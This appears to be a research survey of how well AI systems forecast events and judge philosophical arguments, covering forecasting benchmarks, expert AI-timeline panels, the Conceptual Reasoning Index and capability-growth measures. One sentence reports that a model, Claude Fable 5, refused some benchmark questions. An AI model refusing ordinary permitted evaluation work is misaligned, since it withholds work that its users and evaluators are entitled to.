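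The November study used Freeciv to test conditional forecasts rather than causal ones. Each of 24 models made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened later in the game, and forecast again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

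The models were also bad at ordinary Freeciv questions, so this doesn't show that conditional reasoning is their particular weakness. None of them beat a simple base rate taken from other games when an event was neither very unlikely nor nearly certain, and only nine beat it on rare events.

Lee and colleagues tested causal forecasts with Starsim, a disease simulator. Models read a report on an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people, then predicted new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in this analysis beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. When predicting the outbreak without a vaccine, though, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report.

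These results probably understate what the best AI systems can do, because the researchers chose the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could. There is also no useful human baseline to compare them with yet. In the June paper's pilot, ten people answered 24 Freeciv questions, and their average forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. No one knows whether skill in simulated worlds carries over to the real world.

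### Predicting the results of real trials

Outside a game, researchers can measure causal effects with randomised trials, which rule out confounders. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised, and asked the models to predict the results. The models had no web access, and the results first appeared after the models' training data ended.

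The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Most of the effects were small, so always predicting no effect would also have produced mostly small errors. A fairer measure is the average squared error. Astra's was 0.021, almost 50% lower than the 0.040 from always predicting no effect. Always predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035.

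The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did 75% to 83% of the time.

This is the best evidence that AI can forecast causal effects in the real world, but it has important gaps. Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same results, so the study can't show how AI compares with experts. It also covers only studies with detailed plans and measurable outcomes, whose results may be the easiest to predict. A government considering a tariff or a military alliance has no trial plan to give the model and will never have trial results to check the forecast against.

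### What the LEAP panel expects from AI

Decisions about AI policy depend on forecasts of AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute collects these forecasts every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. In the early surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level when they were surveyed.

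In April–May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as an AI system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because these dates depend on that condition, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

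Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. In the spring survey, 58% of experts expected AI to make people in the US better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 37% of the public agreed, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse.

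### The record so far

In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, according to Alexander. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

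One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But other forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd, a LEAP panellist, predicted that the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score had reached 94% by September.

In the spring LEAP survey, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of the software tasks AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Their median predictions were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

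Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment quotes a February 2026 LEAP report in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. AI reached statistical parity with the superforecasters five months later, though parity is easier to reach than a higher score. A straight-line projection that Bastani and colleagues published in October 2025 was closer, missing by about four months. They contrasted the guesses of two pundits, Nate Silver (10–15 years) and Tyler Cowen (1–2 years).

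Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

However, forecasters have sometimes expected too much. Before the results of Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

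| Group | With AI models and the internet | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 40% | 30% |
| Median superforecaster | 16% | 8% |
| Median of all forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Superforecasters came closest, but even they expected AI to double the success rate. This is a single small trial, so it doesn't establish that people generally overestimate uplift. But it does show that people can underestimate what AI can do and still overestimate how much it helps people.

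### Why these forecasts are hard to score

Rare events provide little data. If a forecaster rules out 100 unrelated disasters that each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens and the forecaster's record looks perfect. Parry and colleagues asked their panel for the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. What happens in 2028 is unlikely to show who was right.

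Simulations make it easier to test forecasts of rare events, because researchers can replay a world until they have seen many of them. Lee and colleagues asked models to estimate the probability of each of 940 rare events in an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models overestimating less.

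Long-range forecasts take years to resolve, but researchers can check sooner whether they are coherent. Coherent forecasts can still be wrong, but incoherent ones contain a mistake. For example, someone might give a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 60% chance that it won't, when the two should add up to 100%. A bookmaker could then offer them a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, on which they are certain to lose. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies such checks to forecasts of stock returns several years away.

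Forecasters can also look for errors that grow with the horizon. In Freeciv, models gave values that the outcome should have exceeded at most 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded those values 56% of the time. In historical records of US measles cases, the figure was 82% at 20 weeks ahead. The models underestimated how much things can grow, as forecasters of AI progress have done, though the causes may differ.

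Trend breaks are hard to forecast because good forecasters usually bet on the status quo, which fails when the world changes quickly. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasts about mathematics, coding and long tasks then all missed. If these misses share a cause, they are closer to one mistake than to three, which makes them weaker evidence about forecasters' general skill than their number suggests.

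Judging these forecasts early also skews the results toward underestimates. A forecast of AI's best score at the end of 2026 can prove too low by April, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. An October review like Todd's will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters make both equally often. This skew cannot account for a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it is a reason to wait for the full results before deciding how biased forecasters are.

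Finally, a forecast can change the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem in the field. If an AI system warns the mayor that deaths are likely, and the mayor orders an evacuation and nobody dies, the warning will look like an error even if it saved lives. To score it fairly, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the mayor had ignored it.

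## How well does AI reason about philosophical questions?

Many important decisions depend on philosophical questions, such as whether a mayor may risk rescuers' lives for people who refuse to leave their homes, or how much the interests of people not yet born should count when a city plans its flood defences. Researchers will never be able to score answers to these questions the way they can eventually score most forecasts, so people have to settle them largely by argument.

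The best AI systems have become fairly good at judging philosophical arguments, as measured against a small group of expert raters, but they still agree with the experts less than the experts agree with each other. There is much less evidence about whether AI can produce good philosophy of its own, and philosophers disagree about how valuable that philosophy would be.

### Scoring arguments without an answer key

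*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "conceptual" if it has no accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. The question of whether humans have free will is conceptual, unlike the question of whether a chemical causes cancer. Practical problems often involve both kinds of question. When a country chooses a voting system, mathematicians can prove that certain requirements contradict each other, but they can't prove which requirements capture fairness.

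A benchmark needs something to compare a model's answers with, but nobody has a list of the correct moral theories. Cooper and colleagues therefore test how well a model judges arguments. They assume that people who disagree about a conclusion can often still agree about whether a particular objection to it is good.

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Bob could object that it conflicts with our intuitions about cases where killing one person would save five, or that it breaks down when the total amount of wellbeing is infinite. Neither objection settles whether utilitarianism is true. The first is more central to the theory, though it will always depend on intuition. The second is harder to dispute, but it is nearly irrelevant if Alice has said she is only discussing finite cases.

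The 2025 dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short position texts on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. The positions come from books, online forums, students' coursework and the researchers themselves. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. Cooper and colleagues deliberately added critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed, which makes the test harder for models. Experts then rated each critique, taking about 5–15 minutes for a short one.

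### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position text claims to bridge the is/ought gap, the apparent impossibility of deriving a claim about what people ought to do from purely factual premises. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Every belief Aunt Dahlia holds is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

A plausible-sounding but weak critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought", so the argument doesn't start from facts alone. But premise 1 only reports what someone believes, and a person who rejected morality altogether could accept it. A strong critique is that premise 2 is at fault, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

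Three experts rated both critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated the weak one.

| Dimension | What it measures | Weak critique, experts | Weak critique, Opus 4 | Strong critique, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
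| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what it means | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

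Opus 4 noticed that premise 1 describes a belief, but still concluded that it "smuggles in normative content" and called the critique devastating. This was one of its largest mistakes on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of the models' failures, in which they reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving models a few worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

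For the overall rating, raters first multiply a critique's strength by its centrality to estimate how far it refutes the whole position. A product of 0.25 means that a reader who was fully convinced of the position should lose a quarter of their confidence. Raters then adjust for insight, clarity and errors. They give no credit for appeals to authority, so the objection that most philosophers reject a view scores zero for strength. They also give no credit for points that anyone holding the position would already know, such as the possibility that a policy has other downsides.

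A critique can therefore be correct and still get a low overall rating. Another position text is in favor of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it frees them from voting strategically. One critique is that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally may still have to drop one to help the other. Four experts rated this critique between 0.96 and 1.00 for correctness but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, because approval voting could still have its other advantages.

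### How far models agree with the experts

Cooper and colleagues' main measure is the weighted pairwise ranking error. It compares every pair of critiques of the same position. If a human rates one critique h₁ and a worse one h₂, the model's error on that pair is:

- 0 if the model also prefers the first critique
- (h₁ − h₂)/2 if the model rates them equally
- h₁ − h₂ if the model prefers the second critique

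The main rater gave Aunt Dahlia's critics 1.00 and 0.00, so a model that preferred the weaker critique would have an error of 1 on that pair. If the human ratings were 0.45 and 0.43, the error for putting them in the wrong order would be only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may just be noise. The model's score is its error averaged over the pairs for each position, and then over positions.

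However, the measure depends only on the order of the ratings. Opus 4 could rate the weak critique 0.9 without being penalized, as long as it rated the strong one higher. Someone who had only the weak critique would then get little help from the rating in deciding whether to believe it.

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest average error, at 0.080, compared with 0.146 for the older GPT-4o and 0.173 for random ratings. The experts also compared GPT-5 with a human, using a second measure that averages the size of the errors across the dimensions. On 209 critiques, the ratings of a second expert, Caspar Oesterheld, differed by 0.139 from the first ratings of the main rater, Emery Cooper. GPT-5's differed by 0.208, or about 50% more.

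### Does "thinking" help?

Many models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers train this reasoning largely on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and the training has led to rapid progress in both fields. If it also made models better at philosophy, judgment might improve as a by-product of capability.

In 2025, thinking before answering barely reduced models' ranking error. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of the same or closely related models, one with thinking and one without. Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The largest change in either direction was 0.015, smaller than the margin of error on any of the scores. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell slightly with thinking, from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112.

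Their best guess is that skills learned from mathematics and code don't carry over to conceptual questions. That would be an important reason for judgment to lag behind capability, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The standard prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the "non-thinking" versions did some reasoning. The comparison therefore shows only that the special training added little. The models are also more than a year old. Newer models gain little from higher effort settings on decision-theory questions, but they already answer nearly all of those correctly. Repeating the comparison on hard arguments with 2026 models would be a much better test.

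### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents an index that combines three benchmarks into one score. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published the index with Anthropic in August. Cooper and colleagues hope that measuring conceptual reasoning will help developers improve it selectively, a proposal that a later section examines.

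| Benchmark | Weight | What counts toward the index | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) | 60% | Ratings of 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts | About 85 |
| ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) | 20% | 567 checks for consistent answers | 100 |
| DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) | 20% | 407 multiple-choice questions | About 100 |

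LMCA uses the same approach as the 2025 dataset on a larger scale, and its items look like the Aunt Dahlia example. According to the research group Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A model whose ratings rose and fell exactly in line with the experts' would score 100, but the estimated ceiling is 85 because human ratings contain noise that even an ideal judge could not predict.

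ACCoRD applies coherence checks, like those for long-range forecasts, to conceptual questions. One check is that the probability of A must be at least as high as the probability of A and B together. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that fish are conscious and, in a separate run, gives a 45% chance that both fish and insects are conscious. At least one answer must be wrong, and researchers can tell this without knowing whether fish or insects are conscious. Models generated nearly 14,000 such checks, but only the 567 that the researchers approved by hand count toward the index.

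DTBench covers situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what someone else has done or will do. The classic case is Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A second contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the second box receive $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1 million), and people who take both receive $11,000 (0.01 × $1 million + $1,000).

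Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because that choice is good evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer change what is in the boxes, and taking both always adds $1,000. (Conditional and causal forecasts of the mayor's evacuation differ in the same way.) Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, but the question of what each one recommends has a correct answer. DTBench scores models on questions of this kind. Epoch AI notes that random guessing gets 40% of them right, and that another 130 questions, about which choice the model itself favours, don't count towards the score.

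On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score on the index, 73.6 ± 2.1 (95% interval). Random guessing scores 0, and the estimated ceiling is about 91, the weighted sum (0.6 × 85) + (0.2 × 100) + (0.2 × 100). Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and a later section compares that growth with growth in capability. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating in about mid-2027.

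Progress has been uneven across the three parts. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, while the best models on LMCA and ACCoRD scored well below those benchmarks' ceilings. DTBench is the only one of the three with an ordinary answer key, so its questions are hardly conceptual by Cooper and colleagues' definition. The near-perfect scores on it mostly show that models can work out what a theory implies, not that they can judge whether to accept it.

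Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but worse on the index. At two other companies, the strongest general model also scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. This suggests that, among the top models, greater general capability does not always come with better conceptual reasoning. But the evidence is weak, partly because Fable 5 refused some questions and Opus 5 answered them in its place.

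### Whose judgment are models matching?

A high LMCA score means that a model agrees with particular raters, mostly Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 arguments have only one rating.

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested how much this matters. At least four people separately rated each of 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements. They were supposed to change a rating only if an argument persuaded them. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and raters with opposite views about one critique's conclusion came to agree closely on its strength. This is good evidence for the assumption behind the benchmark.

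The remaining disagreements often resulted from differences in interpretation or intuition. One position was that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can. A critique was that it would be strange to deny that a person born without legs is as unfree to walk as one whose government removed their legs at birth. Three experts rated the critique between 0.70 and 0.78, but Cooper rated it 0.35. If only Cooper had rated it, a model that agreed with the majority would have looked mistaken. The researchers accept that other raters might have produced different results.

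Models may also score well by recognising who wrote a critique rather than by judging its quality. In the 2025 dataset, AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long critiques the researchers wrote were almost always strong. The human raters could often tell the source too, even though nobody had told them, so style may have influenced their ratings.

Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best AI judges, which makes agreement between humans and AI look better than it should. She felt that the AI's opinions did little more than prompt a second look, but this kind of checking corrects human errors only where the models disagree. Errors that humans and models share stay in the data.

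Anthropic's involvement is another reason for caution. Two of the index's six authors work there, and an Anthropic model ranks first. A company can favour its own models without cheating, for example by building a test around the kind of reasoning it already values. But OpenAI's GPT-5 came first in the 2025 ranking, which also had an Anthropic researcher among its authors, so the method does not automatically favour Claude. The LMCA data isn't public, but outsiders can request it. Epoch AI publishes LMCA scores, but it takes them from the index's own leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

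Models and raters may also have learned from the same writing. Among Anthropic's models, those that do better on DTBench's scored questions are also more likely to favor evidential over causal decision theory on the unscored ones (a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.55 for OpenAI's models). The benchmark's developers don't know why. Better reasoning might lead models to that view, or Anthropic might train its models on more text by people who hold it.

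### Judging, originating and applying arguments

The index measures how well models judge existing arguments, but philosophers also have to come up with new ones. It is much easier to see that premise 2 is the flaw in Aunt Dahlia's argument once someone has pointed it out. To test originality, Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique and a second model rate it after seeing human ratings of other critiques of the same position. They say the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add such a measure to the index. But this method will miss any errors that both models overlook.

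Consistency is also much easier to achieve than truth, and a perfectly consistent moral view can still be terrible. A model that gave a 50% chance that fish are conscious, and a 50% chance that both fish and insects are, would pass the ACCoRD check without doing any reasoning about either.

Other recent tests measure whether models can reconstruct or apply moral arguments, and they show how easily a test can underrate a model. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses arguments from encyclopedia articles about three moral theories. One argument is that pleasure is not the only thing of value, because it is reasonable to refuse a machine that would give you a lifetime of pleasant illusions. The models were given either the premises or the conclusion and had to supply the other.

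Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing claims and surplus ones. The scores were low partly because models often listed three to six conclusions when the answer key had one. A model that gives four conclusions, one of them right, scores 0.4. When Kierans and colleagues tried other formats on five newer models, such as stating how many premises to give, each model's best score was between 0.65 and 0.68. Those scores overstate the models' performance because the researchers chose the best format for each model afterwards. When every model got the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

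Removing the encyclopedia text did little harm to the models' performance and often improved it. The models had probably learned these famous arguments in training, so the test may measure memory as much as reasoning. The test also has no human baseline, and its AI grader agreed only moderately with a human grader.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) supports the view that poor testing explains some of the poor results. Models had done poorly at weighing several moral considerations on earlier benchmarks, but with better prompting, even some smaller models did well on the four moral-reasoning abilities the paper tests. Neither study shows that models can apply a theory soundly to a case unlike any they have read about. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with LePhilBench, which tests separately whether a model understands a theory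 of law and whether it can use the theory in legal reasoning. The second skill matters in practice because judges with different theories can reach different verdicts from the same statutes and precedents.

### Can it matter who wrote an argument?

Philosophers are already using AI to write. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran detection software on a sample of 11,954 papers published since 2021 and estimated that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the choice of detector and on how many false alarms one accepts. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the AI-assisted work.

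In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Goldstein, in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" working with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. The article is therefore evidence about a philosopher and an AI working together, not about the AI alone. Its publication isn't a clean test of quality either, because the journal wanted to start a debate about scholarship, according to Linacre (2026) in *Philosophically speaking*.

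Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions. In a blog post excerpted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But he argues that readers have limited time and often can't check every detail, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention, and an expert's decision to write something provides it. He adds that approving an AI's draft is no substitute, because people let an approximate word pass when they read but search for the right one when they write.

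Some readers' experience supports this. One said that before AI, they assumed a difficult passage was worth the effort to understand, but with Claude's writing they no longer knew whether one made sense at all.

Dale Miller, another philosopher, replied that Schwitzgebel's argument applies better to an unknown paper on the internet than to a journal article. If experts have reviewed an article and a demanding journal has accepted it, the author's identity adds much less. A logician answered that published papers still vary a lot in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the subject far more than any reviewer. Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words but doubted that journals could enforce the rule, because they have no reliable public way to verify who wrote a text. Editors would come to trust authors they already knew, which would undermine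 anonymous review.

Schwitzgebel's case also depends on his premise that human experts "think differently and better" than language models. The LMCA results give this premise some support, since the best models still fall short of expert agreement. If models reach that level next year, the results will no longer suggest that experts are better at judging arguments, though experts may still be better at writing them. The practical case for human authorship would remain, because reviewers' time is scarce even if some AI-generated submissions are good. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that such submissions have flooded some journals and that some referees have used AI to write their reports.

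### What is philosophy for?

When GPT-4 was a leading model, Clay and Ontiveros argued in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that such tools could matter as much to philosophy as the invention of writing. They imagined software that would map how thousands of claims support or contradict one another, or answer as a particular philosopher would. Their claim was about uplift, that better tools would help philosophers find objections and errors and so come to hold more true views.

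Rebecca Lowe, who has a doctorate in philosophy, was more impressed with AI's own ability. Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024) takes its title from her description of OpenAI's o1 model. She added that some of her conversations with professional philosophers had been much more philosophical than those with o1.

In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Daniel Kaufman argues that philosophy is closer to literature, in which the writer's voice and history matter. He rejects the view that its purpose is to accumulate truths, because philosophers have disagreed about free will and morality for millennia and refuted theories keep coming back. If that were its purpose, he says, the method wouldn't matter, just as nobody would care how researchers found a cure for cancer. He adds that subjects such as beauty and obligation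 involve human feelings that an AI lacks, and that arguing with other people is an essential part of philosophy.

One commenter replied that Kaufman counts only the failures. Philosophers once debated whether matter is made of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning. These questions seem less philosophical now because scientists have made much progress on them. Another commenter, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, argued that philosophy produces results even when it doesn't settle the main question. Philosophers may not know which theory of mind is true, but they know which objections each theory faces and which versions fail. Testing many versions of a theory against many objections is largely mechanical, and AI should be very good at it.

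Jimenez-Cordero's reply is persuasive about this kind of work, which is also close to what LMCA measures, but it doesn't address Kaufman's point about conversation. A third commenter noted that even if philosophy aims at truth, philosophers may gain something from working out an idea themselves that they wouldn't get from reading the answer.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

The first AI Philosophy Competition will test whether AI can write good philosophy, which the benchmarks mostly don't measure. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore are organising it, with funding from Forethought Research. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, the organisers want to measure AI's philosophical ability in a way that is transparent to other philosophers.

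Entrants in an AI essay contest could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though people could give some guidance, and entrants had to report how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Cian Dorr and Branden Fitelson. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

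In *AI Philosophy Competition* (Leiter Reports, 2026), Brian Leiter was ambivalent about the contest. He thought the judges were good but leaned toward technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect AI to do better. He joked that philosophy departments can stop hiring formal epistemologists if the judges decide that AI's formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) is as good as human work.

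The contest's winning essays will show what AI can do with skilled help rather than what it usually does, because they will be the best of many attempts and people will have chosen the methods and what to submit. Since the judges will compare AI essays with one another, their ranking won't show whether the winner is as good as a typical journal article. Their comments may be more informative. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar's warning that AI can already produce a "superficially-plausible" philosophy paper in a single attempt. Expert judges who read closely are well placed to judge whether the best essays are more than that.

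## Are judgment scores rising as fast as capability scores?

AI judgment scores are rising steadily, but researchers have not agreed on how to compare their growth with that of capability scores, and different methods give different answers. The largest recorded gains are in work that is easy to check, especially mathematics. AI judgment looks weakest where feedback is hardest to get. This suggests that judgment is behind capability, but not necessarily that the gap is growing.

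### Two measures of general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because the best scores eventually approach 100% and no longer separate one model from another. Epoch AI solves this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the models that took it, much as a school could compare pupils who sat different exams if some of them sat both. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

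expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ECI − difficulty)))

A model whose ECI equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is steep, a small gain in ECI produces a large gain in the score.

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (those with a "thinking" mode). Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year. On its trend line, the best score would be about 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Epoch AI's profile *Claude Opus 4.5* lists the best score so far as 173, so growth does not seem to have slowed. However, Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, and Opus 4.5's score has moved from 150 to 152 since September, so a point or two of the 173 may come from the refit.

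METR measures AI capability in units of time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it paid people to complete software tasks, averaged the times of those who succeeded, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and nearly two hours for o3 (2025). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The estimate from the old tasks was 165 days for the same period.

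The two measures are consistent. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, and a doubling every 131 days also comes to 2.8 a year.

METR's measure has become very noisy for the latest models, because few of its tasks are still too hard for them. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the recent rate of doubling, that range covers about 16 months of progress.

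### Why the rates have no common unit

On ForecastBench, Bastani and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, with an early version of Grok 4.20 that ran a year later. The Brier score fell from 0.117 to 0.102, an improvement of 0.015 points. The ECI rises by 14 points a year, but this can't be compared directly with the change in Brier score because the ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If it had given GPT-5 a score of 230 instead, the index would rise by 70 points a year for the same models.

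Changes of speed on a single scale are more meaningful. The rate of capability growth rose from six to fourteen, a factor of 2.3 in any units, which is good evidence that growth sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The size of the speedup is less certain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated it at 90% on the ECI and 40% on METR's time horizon.

Even a comparison of trends depends on the choice of scale. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 2 hours. At METR's recent growth rate, the best model would reach about 14 hours a year later and about 95 hours the year after that. The yearly gain would rise from about 12 hours to about 81, but the number of doublings would be the same each year. The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), which tests how well models judge philosophical arguments, has risen roughly in a straight line. A chart of hours beside the CRI would show capability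 accelerating while judgment rises steadily, but a chart of doublings beside the CRI would show two roughly straight lines.

### When does AI reach a human level?

Researchers can avoid the problem of comparing different units by choosing a human standard for each kind of work and asking when AI reached it. On ForecastBench, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity overall in July. AI has not yet reached the level of expert agreement on philosophical arguments, and may not until at least mid-2027.

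AI has not reached human level at ordinary office work either. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) tested newer models the following month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

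By this method, one kind of judgment, forecasting, is ahead of capability. AI forecasts about as well as some of the best forecasters in the world, but it can't do a research organisation's everyday work as well as the staff do.

But the result depends heavily on which people researchers compare AI with. The best model was already about level with the public's median forecast on ForecastBench in July 2024, two years before AI caught up with superforecasters. The date can also depend on the test. In the same month that the institute reported parity, Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, extended Metaculus' trend and estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus' scale, compared with 36 for top professionals.

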